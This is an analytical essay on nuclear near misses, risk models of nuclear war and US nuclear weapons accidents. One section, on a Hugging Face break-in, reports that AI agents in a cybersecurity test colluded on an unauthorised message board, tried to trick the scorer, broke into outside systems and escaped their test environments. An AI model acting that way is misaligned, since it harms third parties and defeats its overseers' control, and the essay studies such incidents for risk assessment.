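Kramar's 25% is based on a version in which two of the three officers who had to agree to fire wanted to do so. But Lewis and colleagues cite testimony that the deputy political officer also helped persuade Savitsky to surface. An order to ready the torpedo also wouldn't prove that Savitsky meant to use it. The captain of another of the submarines gave such an order mainly for show, because he feared that his political officer would report him for hesitating.

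Three senior officers had to agree to a launch. The captain's orders allowed nuclear use only if depth charges broke the hull, the submarine came under fire on the surface, or Moscow commanded it. The crew would also have had to carry out the launch. All these barriers depended on frightened people who were out of contact with their superiors.

Firing B-59's nuclear torpedo would have been the first use of a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but a wider nuclear war would also have required Kennedy to respond with nuclear weapons. The incident may therefore have come fairly close to nuclear use while remaining much further from all-out war.

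### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On the night of 25 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had orders to pass such warnings to his superiors at once, but he reported this one as a false alarm. He doubted that a real first strike would involve so few missiles, and the system could not detect their trails. Petrov later suggested that reflected sunlight had triggered the warning.

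If Petrov had passed on the warning, a launch would still have required the general staff to believe it and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, to give the order. Lewis and colleagues accept that someone higher up might have reached the same conclusion as Petrov. But proof would have come too late, because Soviet leaders had only eight to ten minutes to retaliate and another 15 to 20 minutes passed before it was clear that Petrov was right. Preventing a launch would therefore have depended on people being willing to doubt the computer or to wait.

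Such alarms were apparently frequent, according to a former head of Soviet nuclear command and control. If so, there were more near misses than the lists show, but each was probably less dangerous, because officers learn to distrust a system that keeps raising false alarms.

The alarm of 25 January 1995 went further up the chain of command. Norwegian scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights, and on Russian radar it looked like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the message probably never reached the radar operators. Within minutes an aide brought President Boris Yeltsin a briefcase for authorising a nuclear launch. Yeltsin talked with a general by phone for several minutes, until the rocket's path showed it would land outside Russia.

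For Russia to launch, Yeltsin would have had to decide that a single rocket was an attack, and his commanders would have had to obey his order. A lone missile was an unlikely way to start a nuclear war, though some Russians feared that one might disable their radars before a larger strike. The radar was also tracking the rocket correctly, so waiting a few minutes was enough to show that it was not an attack. Petrov's alarm never reached Andropov, but it was arguably more dangerous, because evidence that it was false would have arrived only after the time to retaliate had run out.

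### Luck or good judgment

Tertrais concludes that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons were responsible and careful, and that the incidents ranged from not so close to very distant. The historian Gavin thinks there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. By contrast, Lewis, Pelopidas and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky.

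Lewis and colleagues also credit careful people with preventing disaster, often by disobeying the rules. The two sides disagree mainly about whether someone else in the same position would have done the same. If nearly any officer would have doubted a report of five missiles, the Soviet system had a strong safeguard. But Petrov was covering another man's shift that night, and Lewis and colleagues think his scientific background let him analyse the data in a way a regular operator could not.

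A false warning in November 1962 comes close to testing the role of luck. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States, had a telephone code to signal that a Soviet attack was imminent. After his arrest, both his British and American contacts received the signal. The British officer guessed that the Soviets had caught Penkovsky and told nobody in London or Washington. The American passed the warning to his superiors. The two officers' different reactions to the same alarm support the case for luck, but the American's superiors responded only with more checks, which supports Tertrais.

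Tertrais is convincing about most incidents on a long list of near misses, since several barriers to nuclear use remained. His verdict is harder to accept for the B-59 and Petrov incidents, where so much depended on a few people.

### Missing incidents and inflated ones

Lewis and colleagues warn that their cases may be only a small part of the total. They found no reported incident in China and know even less about North Korea. A commenter on Wildeford's post noted that six of its ten incidents were mainly American, three were mainly Soviet or Russian, and one involved both countries. None came from the other seven nuclear states. The American count is probably higher partly because the United States releases more documents.

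Secrecy also makes it hard to judge known incidents. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed a nuclear attack in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on alert. Soviet archives have released nothing on how the leadership reacted. British defence intelligence called the Soviet response unprecedented, but a Soviet general who was at headquarters said nobody there believed an attack was imminent.

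Retelling can inflate the count. Lewis and colleagues describe how Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call about 220 incoming Soviet missiles, then another saying there were 2,200. He was a minute away from telling Carter when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. They date this to June 1980, but later in the same report they link it to the November 1979 alarm, so a reader could easily count it twice. Another contributor to the Future of Life Institute's page refers to B-59 under the title "Soviet Sub Captain Decides to Fire Nuclear Torpedo", which presents a disputed story as fact.

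Secrecy can hide whole incidents, so the true number of near misses is probably higher than the shorter lists suggest. The famous ones were probably less close to disaster than in popular accounts, since retelling mostly makes incidents sound worse.

### Whether accidental risk has fallen

Wildeford's ten incidents occurred about once every five years through January 1995, and none occurred in the next 27 years. Even allowing for uncertainty about the earlier rate, a gap that long would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

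That calculation assumes that recent incidents would be public by now. The United States generally declassifies documents after 25 years, so when Wildeford wrote in May 2022, only the first two years or so of the gap were old enough for their documents to be declassified. At the old rate, we would expect about half an incident in that time, so finding none is little evidence of a decline. Some alarms become public sooner, as the one over the Norwegian rocket did on the day of the launch, so the whole gap is still evidence of a decline, but weaker than it first appears.

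Wildeford gives good reasons to expect a decline, including better detection technology, fewer weapons and calmer relations after the Cold War. A commenter replied that China's adoption of launch on warning, a policy of firing before incoming missiles land, had raised the risk by at least half. The commenter did not show how they calculated that figure, but a third large warning system creates new opportunities for error.

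Crises have also continued. The last two Chatham House cases are confrontations between India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2001–02, and two of Bunn's four crises have happened since 2022. Even if false alarms are now rarer, one during such a crisis would be especially dangerous.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, investigated with the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in its own closed environment, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick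 it.

The agents obtained some private data, so the break-in was an actual security failure. It can only have been a near miss for something worse, and people disagree about what that was. In a nuclear near miss, the outcome avoided is clearly a detonation, so historians can list what still stood in the way. For an AI incident, someone has to choose the outcome before anyone can make such a list.

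Suppose the outcome is agents running for a month outside their developer's control. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents had gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters by 19 July. A security alert that day prompted an investigation, and staff began stopping the tests. The remaining barriers were the monitoring system and the staff's ability to shut the agents down. The agents' aims may have been another barrier, since Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

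However, the independent investigators looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the safeguards worked, so their findings cannot show how likely these barriers were to fail. Many more barriers remained between the incident and human extinction, and nobody has a reliable list of them. The incident could have been fairly close to a lasting escape and very far from extinction, much as B-59 may have been closer to one detonation than to all-out war.

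OpenAI made a more modest claim when it called the incident a "warning shot". The company described it as evidence that, without proper safeguards, agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. That can be true even if no catastrophe was near. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its instructions and what it did to conceal this. Investigators can judge both from records of the agent's behaviour, without guessing what might have happened. A count of incidents above a certain grade would give a usable rate of misbehaviour, though not a probability of catastrophe.

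Such a count would face the same problems as the nuclear lists. The agents also broke into an application on another company's cloud platform and into OpenAI's own systems, so the episode could count as one incident or three. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (The Decoder) reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. If companies agree, the number of known incidents will probably jump, even if agents behave no worse.

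## From near misses to an annual probability of nuclear war

Multiplying the chances that successive barriers fail gives the danger of a single near miss. Models of the annual risk of nuclear war also include how often dangerous events begin:

annual rate of war = annual rate of starting events × chance that the first barrier fails × chance that the second fails × ...

Each probability is conditional on the earlier failures. Engineers call this approach probabilistic risk assessment and use it for nuclear power plants and spacecraft. It helps estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened, because the early steps toward it have often happened already.

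Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* uses the Concorde airliner to show how the risk of a disaster can be estimated before one happens. Concorde had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a tyre burst on debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the plane came down. Its tyres had been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate of slower airliners' tyres, and more than 10% of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Engineers could therefore have estimated the chances of a tyre failure and a ruptured tank from Concorde's own history, and the chances of a fire and a crash from fires on other aircraft.

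Hellman also compares nuclear deterrence to a coin tossed once a year since 1955, with heads meaning nuclear war. A run of 66 tails is weak evidence about the coin, but it would be worrying if the coin had once teetered on its edge before falling on tails. He thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk in those 66 years.

### Hellman's Cuban crisis

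In 2008 Hellman published what he believes was the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. He was working alone, so he modelled only one route to war, a new crisis over Cuba. His Stanford University course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains each factor in his model.

| Step | Hellman's figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a Cuban crisis | 6% a year | Three such events in the 50 years from 1960 |
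| A major crisis follows | 1 in 3 | One of the three led to a crisis |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | Judgment |
| Full-scale war follows | 10–50% | Judgment |

The first three factors give a 0.2–1% annual chance of nuclear use, and all four give a 0.02–0.5% annual chance of full-scale war. At those annual rates, the risk of full-scale war over a 78-year lifetime is between 1.5% and about 32%.

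The three starting events were the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, which helped cause the 1962 crisis, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. Baum and colleagues object that there could easily have been one such event or five, so Hellman should have used ranges for the first two factors as well. They are right that the data are thin, but the number of starting events cancels out of the calculation. Three events in 50 years, one of which became a crisis, give 6% × 1/3, or 2% a year. Six events would have given 12% × 1/6, which is also 2%. The main uncertainty comes from having only one crisis in 50 years to count, which is compatible with any rate from about 0.05% to 11% a year. Hellman now prefers to estimate the rate of crises directly.

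For the third factor, he drew on the opinions of people who were there, which ranged from Bundy's 1% to Kennedy's upper figure of 50%. He discounted the optimists because they lacked important facts. The Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons for repelling an invasion, a possibility American leaders had barely considered. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. An unused version of his television speech announced that the strikes had already taken place. McNamara later said that Soviet troops would "almost surely" have used nuclear weapons against the invaders.

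This is a good reason to think the crisis was more dangerous than Bundy believed, but it does not show that the risk was at least 10%. A lower limit of 1% would reduce the bottom of Hellman's final range from 0.02% to 0.002% a year. He has since recalled using 1%, although his handout and a news report, *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), both give 10%.

The fourth factor is a guess about something even harder to imagine. Hellman suspects that Kennedy's odds already referred to full-scale war, which would make this factor unnecessary, but he included it to avoid seeming alarmist. He calls the final range a lower bound because it leaves out every crisis that does not involve Cuba, but this holds only if his guesses about Cuba are not too high.

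In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) estimates the annual risk of nuclear war by elimination instead of multiplication. The long record of non-use makes an annual risk of 10% very unlikely. If the risk were 0.1%, current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war, which he finds too optimistic. He therefore settles on about 1%, meaning somewhere from 0.3% to 3%.

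The argument against 10% is sound, but the one against 0.1% depends mostly on intuition. Hellman reports that the vast majority of the roughly 1,000 people he informally polled agreed with him. But with one major crisis every 66 years, an annual risk of 0.1% implies a 6.6% chance of war per crisis. This is higher than Bundy's estimate and lower than Kennedy's, so the evidence from 1962 does not rule out 0.1%.

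### False alarms in the United States and Russia

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models a different route to nuclear war. In an inadvertent war, one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is retaliation. The American warning system has three levels of response, and the researchers had data from 1977 to 1983 on the first two.

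| Level | What leads to it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference | One sensor system indicates a possible attack | 43 to 255 times a year |
| Threat Assessment Conference | A second type of sensor confirms it | None or two a year |
| Missile Attack Conference | Officers have high confidence in the warning and brief the president | None known |

Over the seven years, 999 alarms reached the first level and six reached the second. Barrett and colleagues assume that the Soviet and Russian system works much the same way, and they count the 1995 Norwegian rocket alarm as its only known case at the third level.

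They combine these figures in a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that could produce an accident. The model multiplies the probabilities of failures that must all occur for an accident to happen, and adds the rates of alternative routes to an accident. There are four routes, because the alarm can come in a crisis or a calm period, and can be caused by an ordinary error or a terrorist's nuclear explosion.

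Much depends on whether officers identify an alarm as false before leaders run out of time to decide. The model treats the time needed as random, with an average of about 3.5 minutes, so the share of alarms still unresolved after w minutes is

e^(−w / 3.5)

If Russian leaders have 16 minutes to assess an alarm, which is typical for an apparent attack by land-based missiles, about 1% of alarms are still unresolved when that time runs out. If the apparent attack comes from a submarine near the Russian coast, they have almost no time, and nearly every alarm is unresolved.

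The least certain input is whether a leader would launch. For calm periods, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) uses one past case, in which Yeltsin did not launch. The rule of succession turns this into an average launch probability of 1 in 3. The supplement has no past cases for crises, so it treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. It takes the annual chance of a crisis from Hellman, with 2% as the most likely value and 6% as the highest, and assumes that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days.

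The researchers then ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from its range.

| Assumption | Median annual risk | Average annual risk | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm could cause a launch at any time | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02–7% |
| A false alarm could cause a launch only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001–5% |

The averages are higher than the medians because a minority of runs produce very high risks. Calm periods and crises each contribute about half of the 2% average.

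A calculation with round numbers shows where the calm half comes from. If two countries each had six second-level alarms every seven years, there would be about 1.7 a year, or 63 in the 37 years the model covers. If none of the 63 had gone further, the rule of succession would give the next one a 1 in 65 chance of reaching the president. Multiplying 1.7 by 1/65 and by the 1 in 3 chance of a launch gives 0.9% a year. The number of alarms again nearly cancels out, so the result depends mostly on the 37 years without a war and a guess about whether leaders would launch.

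The crisis half of the estimate looks too high. Dividing an average risk of 1% a year by an average crisis rate of 2.7% a year gives roughly a 40% chance that any given crisis ends in an inadvertent war. That is within Kennedy's range for any war, inadvertent or deliberate, in 1962. The 40% figure comes largely from assuming that leaders have a 50% chance of launching, and there is no evidence for or against that assumption. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give less weight to specific outputs than to the ranges and overall trends.

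### Fourteen routes and no total

Baum and colleagues later tried to cover every route to nuclear war with a model of 14 scenarios. In six, a state knowingly strikes first after a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis has escalated, on purpose or by mistake. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes that another state has attacked it with nuclear weapons. Four of these begin with a real explosion, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb, and four with a false alarm. Only three of the 14 scenarios involve deliberate escalation, where deterrence should work best.

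The total risk would be the sum of the 14 rates, each multiplied by the chance that the scenario ends in war. Baum and colleagues do not calculate it because experts disagree about how close their 59 near misses came to war. They write that any total would take so much guesswork that it would probably be badly wrong. Their counts are also uneven because they searched more thoroughly for some kinds of incident than for others. For example, they found no cases of a weapon nearly exploding by accident on foreign soil, but they searched only briefly, so this does not show that the risk is zero.

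### The simplest calculation

A much simpler method applies the rule of succession twice. Take a list of 16 close calls in the 69 years from 1953 to 2022, none of which ended in a detonation. The chance of a close call in a given year is (16 + 1) / (69 + 2), or 24%. The chance that a close call ends in a detonation is (0 + 1) / (16 + 2), or 5.6%. Together they give

17/71 × 1/18 ≈ 1.3% a year

This seems to use the near misses, but they make almost no difference. For n close calls in T years, the formula is

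(n + 1) / (n + 2) × 1 / (T + 2)

The first fraction is close to 1 for any list of reasonable length, so the result is approximately 1 / (T + 2), the estimate based only on years without nuclear use. A longer list raises the rate of close calls but lowers the estimated danger of each by nearly the same factor.

The number of close calls affects the estimate only if the danger of each one is estimated from other evidence, such as a study of the barriers that remained. The next table applies two assumptions about that danger to the lists from the previous section and to the list of 16. The last column applies the rule of succession twice.

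| List | Each had a 1 in 1,000 chance | Each had a 1 in 100 chance | Rule of succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildeford, 10 in 77 years | 0.01% | 0.13% | 1.2% |
| Lewis and colleagues, 13 in 69 years | 0.02% | 0.19% | 1.3% |
| The 16 close calls, in 69 years | 0.02% | 0.23% | 1.3% |
| Tertrais, 49 candidates in 72 years | 0.07% | 0.68% | 1.3% |
| Baum and colleagues, 59 in 73 years | 0.08% | 0.81% | 1.3% |

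The estimated annual risk ranges from 0.01% to 1.3%, a factor of about 100. The rule of succession gives the highest figure for every list because it assumes no knowledge of the barriers. Much higher figures would conflict with the record. If each of the 59 incidents had carried a 1 in 10 chance of a detonation, the chance of no detonation in any of them would have been 0.2%.

The close calls were not equally close. Suppose the list of 16 includes the Cuban missile crisis, with a 1 in 3 chance of a detonation, and that the other 15 each had a 1 in 1,000 chance. The annual risk is then 0.5%, and 96% of it comes from Cuba. If the chance in Cuba was only 1 in 100, as Bundy thought, the annual risk falls to 0.04%. A new view of Cuba could therefore change the answer more than years of debate about the other 15 incidents.

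### What experts and forecasters estimate

Another approach is to ask people for the probability directly. In 2019 Luisa Rodriguez of Rethink Priorities, a research group, combined several such estimates with the historical record. She put the annual chance of nuclear war at about 1.1%, and of one between the United States and Russia at 0.38%. These are the figures she had to work with, converted to annual rates:

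| Source | Event | Annual chance |
|---|---|---|
| One wartime use in 74 years | Any nuclear war | 1.4% |
| Lugar's 2005 survey, ten-year question | Any nuclear attack | 2.2% |
| A 2008 survey on global catastrophes | A nuclear war that kills at least a million people | 0.39% |
| Professional forecasters, 2018 | A nuclear attack by a state that kills anyone | 0.40% |
| Barrett and colleagues' median | Inadvertent US–Russian war | 0.9% |
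| A 2015 survey of 50 security experts | US–Russian nuclear exchange | 0.24% |
| The same forecasters, 2018 | A nuclear attack by a state that kills someone in Russia | 0.01% |

The unweighted average of the first four rows is 1.1%, and that of the last three is 0.38%. Both averages combine estimates of different events. Barrett and colleagues note that 79% of Lugar's respondents expected any attack to come from terrorists. Counting only the remaining 21% of that survey's figure would lower the first average to about 0.7%. The false-alarm model supplies more than three quarters of the sum behind the 0.38%, so that average does little to confirm the model. Rodriguez warns that her totals are "deceptively precise".

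More recent estimates are lower. In 2022, forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports a median of 4% among superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, and 8% among experts. For human extinction caused by nuclear weapons, the medians were 0.074% and 0.55%. Many of their disagreements about extinction were about the effects of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests.

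Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045 (*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*). The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, according to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* A later article gives the same expert median and presents forecasting as a complement to formal models and war games, according to Harvard Kennedy School.

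To make these figures comparable, the last column of the table below converts them to the 20-year probability of a war that kills at least 10 million people, assuming a constant annual risk. The conversion multiplies estimates of any nuclear use by Hellman's 10–50% chance of escalation, and it assumes that a US–Russian nuclear war would kill at least 10 million. The tournament's figures are minimums because its threshold was a rarer event, the death of more than 10% of humanity.

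| Estimate | Original event | Annual chance of that event | At least 10 million deaths within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, Cuban crisis | Full-scale war | 0.02–0.5% | 0.4–10% |
| Hellman, by elimination | Full-scale war | 0.3–3% | 6–46% |
| Barrett and colleagues | Inadvertent US–Russian war | 0.9% (0.02–7%) | 17% (0.4–77%) |
| 16 close calls, rule of succession | Any detonation | 1.3% | 3–12% |
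| Rodriguez | Any nuclear war | 1.1% | 2–10% |
| Rodriguez, US–Russia | US–Russian nuclear war | 0.38% | 7% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Death of over 10% of humanity | 0.05% | at least 1% |
| Tournament experts | Death of over 10% of humanity | 0.11% | at least 2% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 1% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths | 0.24% | 5% |

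The superforecasters' estimate of 1% is far below the 17% implied by the false-alarm model's median, even though that model covers only one route to war. Some of the gap arises because the modellers give unknown probabilities an average of one third or one half. The conversion also hides a large uncertainty, because the escalation factor alone can change a result fivefold. In a 2025 pilot study, the Carnegie Endowment asked forecasters and experts about both nuclear use and later escalation, which makes it easier to see which step they disagree about.

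One group of superforecasters gave a war that kills 10 million people about the same annual risk, 0.05%, as another group gave a war that kills more than 800 million. This may be because the groups answered in different years and the tournament's question ran to 2100, by when the risk may be higher. But people may also give a small, round probability to any nuclear catastrophe without thinking much about its size. The 81 years without nuclear use are compatible with every central estimate in the table, so nobody can yet say which group is better calibrated.

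An annual risk of 0.05% to 0.5% seems reasonable for a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people. The lower end follows the superforecasters' estimate, and the upper end is the top of Hellman's range for war arising from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. The higher figures depend on the least supported assumptions about how leaders would act.

### Guesses, linked barriers and learning

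Critics can fairly say that the later factors are guesses and that multiplying them by real data makes them look more reliable than they are. Hellman replies that a future study could replace some of the guesses with evidence from war games or from times when non-nuclear deterrence failed. In 2018 the head of American nuclear forces described a war game that ended in global nuclear war. However, war games are imperfect evidence because players know that nobody will die.

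A stronger reply is that these models are better for comparing policies than for estimating the total risk. Barrett and colleagues calculated that keeping missile submarines far enough from the other side's coast to give leaders more time would lower the median risk from 0.9% to 0.5% a year if one country did it, and to 0.3% if both did. Keeping both countries' forces off high alert half of the time, at moments the other side could not detect, would roughly halve the risk. If the modellers overestimated every leader's willingness to launch by a factor of ten, the total would be wrong, but these proportions would change much less.

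The barriers may also fail together. Suppose there are three barriers and each fails 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail in 0.1% of incidents. But suppose one incident in ten happens at such a tense moment that each barrier has a 64% chance of failing, while in the other nine the chance is 4%. Each barrier still fails 10% of the time overall, but all three fail in 2.6% of incidents, 26 times as many.

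The American warning system had a link of this kind. According to the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, its officers gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and were highly confident of an attack if any two showed signs of one. In a crisis the intelligence would already be alarming, so a single faulty sensor could be enough to make them highly confident.

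Hellman answers that multiplying his factors is correct because they are conditional. This holds only if the person estimating each factor imagines a world in which the earlier barriers have just failed. Barrett and colleagues partly address this problem by modelling crises and calm periods separately. Within each, they still treat most inputs as unrelated, and they assume that terrorists would not time an attack to coincide with a crisis.

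People also learn from false alarms, so old incidents may exaggerate today's risk. The American alarm counts are more than 40 years old, and the military stopped releasing new ones in the mid-1980s. Hellman considered this objection in his analysis of Cuba, since only the first of his three starting events led to a crisis. He replied that the other two would not have happened if leaders had learned the right lesson, and kept his estimate of 1 in 3. The reply is weak, because learning would also explain why the two later confrontations stayed calm. But the objection changes his result only slightly, since applying the rule of succession to the two later events alone gives a 1 in 4 chance of a crisis.

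Learning could matter much more for false alarms, but the method of Barrett and colleagues handles it badly. When they lowered the alarm rate in their model, the risk fell by less than the alarms did, because with fewer harmless alarms on record, the rule of succession gives each remaining alarm a higher chance of reaching the president. Fixing a faulty sensor does not actually make the next alarm more dangerous.

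### What a model for AI would lack

A similar model for AI would start with the rate of dangerous incidents, which is hard to estimate while companies record them in different ways or not at all. It would also need a failure rate for each barrier: how many incidents get past automatic monitoring, how many of those get past the staff, and how many continue after someone tries to shut the system down. Barrett and colleagues had seven years of counts for two levels of the American warning system, and those levels were defined by a fixed procedure.

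The final steps would be even harder to estimate. People who took part in the Cuban missile crisis could at least say how close they thought it came to someone launching a nuclear weapon, but nobody has comparable experience of an AI system that escaped control and went on to cause a catastrophe. The barriers might also be closely linked. If a company uses one AI model to monitor another with similar training, both may miss the same problem. Barrett and colleagues could assume that warning systems kept the same basic structure for 37 years, but AI companies replace their models within months, so last year's failure rates may not apply to this year's systems.

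Without those conditional probabilities, a longer list of incidents would not help much. Applying the rule of succession twice to four years of AI incidents, none of them catastrophic, gives an annual risk of about 17% whether the list has 50 entries or 5,000. The rule gives the same figure for four years without a catastrophe when there is no list of incidents.

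## Nuclear weapons accidents as a safety record

Accidents are better evidence than crises about how barriers fail. Engineers can take apart the bombs from a crashed bomber and see which safety devices worked, but nobody can measure how close a leader came to ordering a launch after a false alarm. Most accidents, however, concern a different danger, an explosion that nobody ordered.

In the US military, a "broken arrow" is a serious nuclear weapon accident that does not create a risk of war. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (Center for Defense Information, 1981) reprints the Navy's 1978 code words for weapon mishaps.

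| Code word | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Nucflash | A possible nuclear detonation that could start a war with the Soviet Union |
| Broken arrow | A possible detonation without that risk; a fire or conventional explosion in a weapon; radioactive contamination; the loss or theft of a weapon; or a danger to the public |
| Bent spear | Any other significant incident |
| Dull sword | Any lesser incident |

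### The official list and the longer ones

The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* describes 32 accidents. None caused even a partial nuclear explosion. The department prepared the list after a missile exploded at Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980, according to Unredacted (2013), a blog about declassified documents. The department's researchers searched the records of the armed services and the Department of Energy and applied one definition of an accident to everything they found.

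*How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) traces the official count from 17 accidents in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and 32 in 1980. Maggelet and Oskins removed two events from the 1968 list, including one in which a warhead fell about eight feet and was dented. But they counted a 1964 accident in South Dakota in which the top of a missile, with the warhead inside, fell about 75 feet to the floor of its silo. Nothing exploded or leaked in either fall.

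The department wrote that the list was complete to the best of its knowledge, but Maggelet and Oskins point out that it omits four failed launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island, in the Pacific, in 1962. The department had told the press about at least two of them at the time. The journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote a history of these accidents, has also found errors and missing events, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023). The department also wrote in its introduction that nuclear weapons "are never carried on training flights", but the third entry is the crash of a bomber on a training mission with a weapon aboard.

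The military's internal lists are far longer than the public one. In the 1960s the Defense Atomic Support Agency kept a secret register, *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, that also covered lesser mishaps, and it planned to update the register every quarter. According to NTI, Schlosser obtained a 245-page document that covered only ten years. The Commercial Dispatch (2013) reported that he learned of at least 700 significant accidents and incidents between 1950 and 1968. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study's figure of at least 1,200 American weapons involved in incidents over those years. The public list has 31 accidents for the same period, or about one for every 23 events that Schlosser found.

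All of these figures are American. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation says that many incidents in all nine nuclear states remain wholly or partly classified, and the Soviet record is especially thin. The American rate is a poor estimate of the world rate because nobody outside the other governments can tell whether their crews and weapons were safer than American ones.

### Four accidents

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the plane broke up with two four-megaton bombs aboard. The plane was on airborne alert, the practice of keeping loaded bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. One bomb came down by parachute, and the other fell without one and broke apart.

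Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo (KVPR, 2013). He found that only one of the parachuted bomb's four safety mechanisms, a low-voltage switch, had prevented an explosion. The Commercial Dispatch reports that one of the other three was useless in the air and that the plane's breakup defeated two. Bateman writes in *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"* that two were useless in the air and one failed during the fall. Jones concluded that this model of bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert.

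That switch was not very reliable either. The National Security Archive (2014) reports that the same kind of switch had failed in other incidents. According to a Sandia report published by the archive and summarised by Boing Boing (2014), the impact moved the switch on one of the Goldsboro bombs to "armed". The bomb could have exploded if the impact had not also damaged the switch's contacts.

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with the tanker refuelling it above Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs exploded on impact and scattered radioactive material. The third landed without exploding, and the fourth fell into the sea, and searchers did not recover it until April. Workers removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its bombs. In both accidents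 the bombs contaminated their surroundings, but none produced a nuclear explosion.

In September 1980, a repairman in a Titan II missile silo at Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket, which bounced into the missile and punctured a fuel tank. About eight and a half hours later the fuel vapour exploded, killing one man and injuring 21 others. The blast threw the nine-megaton warhead about 200 yards, by NTI's account, but recovery teams found it intact.

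### Accidents per year and per weapon

The 32 accidents happened over 31 calendar years, so the usual summary of about one a year is correct as an average, but hardly any single year fits it. Five accidents happened in 1950 and none in the next five years. Twelve happened between 1957 and 1959, and only one after 1968.

The US stockpile also grew from about 300 nuclear weapons in 1950 to more than 31,000 in the mid-1960s, then fell to about 24,000 by 1980, according to declassified government totals. Adding up the yearly totals gives about 600,000 weapon-years, where one weapon-year is one weapon in the stockpile for one year.

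| Period | Listed accidents | Accidents per year | Weapon-years | Accidents per 100,000 weapon-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–59 | 19 | 1.9 | 36,000 | 53 |
| 1960–68 | 12 | 1.3 | 247,000 | 4.9 |
| 1969–80 | 1 | 0.1 | 314,000 | 0.3 |
| 1950–80 | 32 | 1.0 | 597,000 | 5.4 |

The accident rate per weapon fell more than tenfold between the 1950s and the 1960s, although the number of accidents a year fell by only about a third. The rate fell by another factor of 15 in 1969–80. This later rate is uncertain because it is based on one accident, but at the 1960–68 rate the stockpile would have produced about 15 accidents over the same period.

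Weapon-years are still a crude measure of exposure, because a bomb in a bunker is much less likely to have an accident than one in a bomber refueling in mid-air. Aircraft were involved in 27 of the 32 accidents, so flights with weapons aboard would be a better denominator. The United States ended airborne alert in 1968, and no aircraft accident appears on the list after Thule. Much of the improvement probably came from flying fewer weapons.

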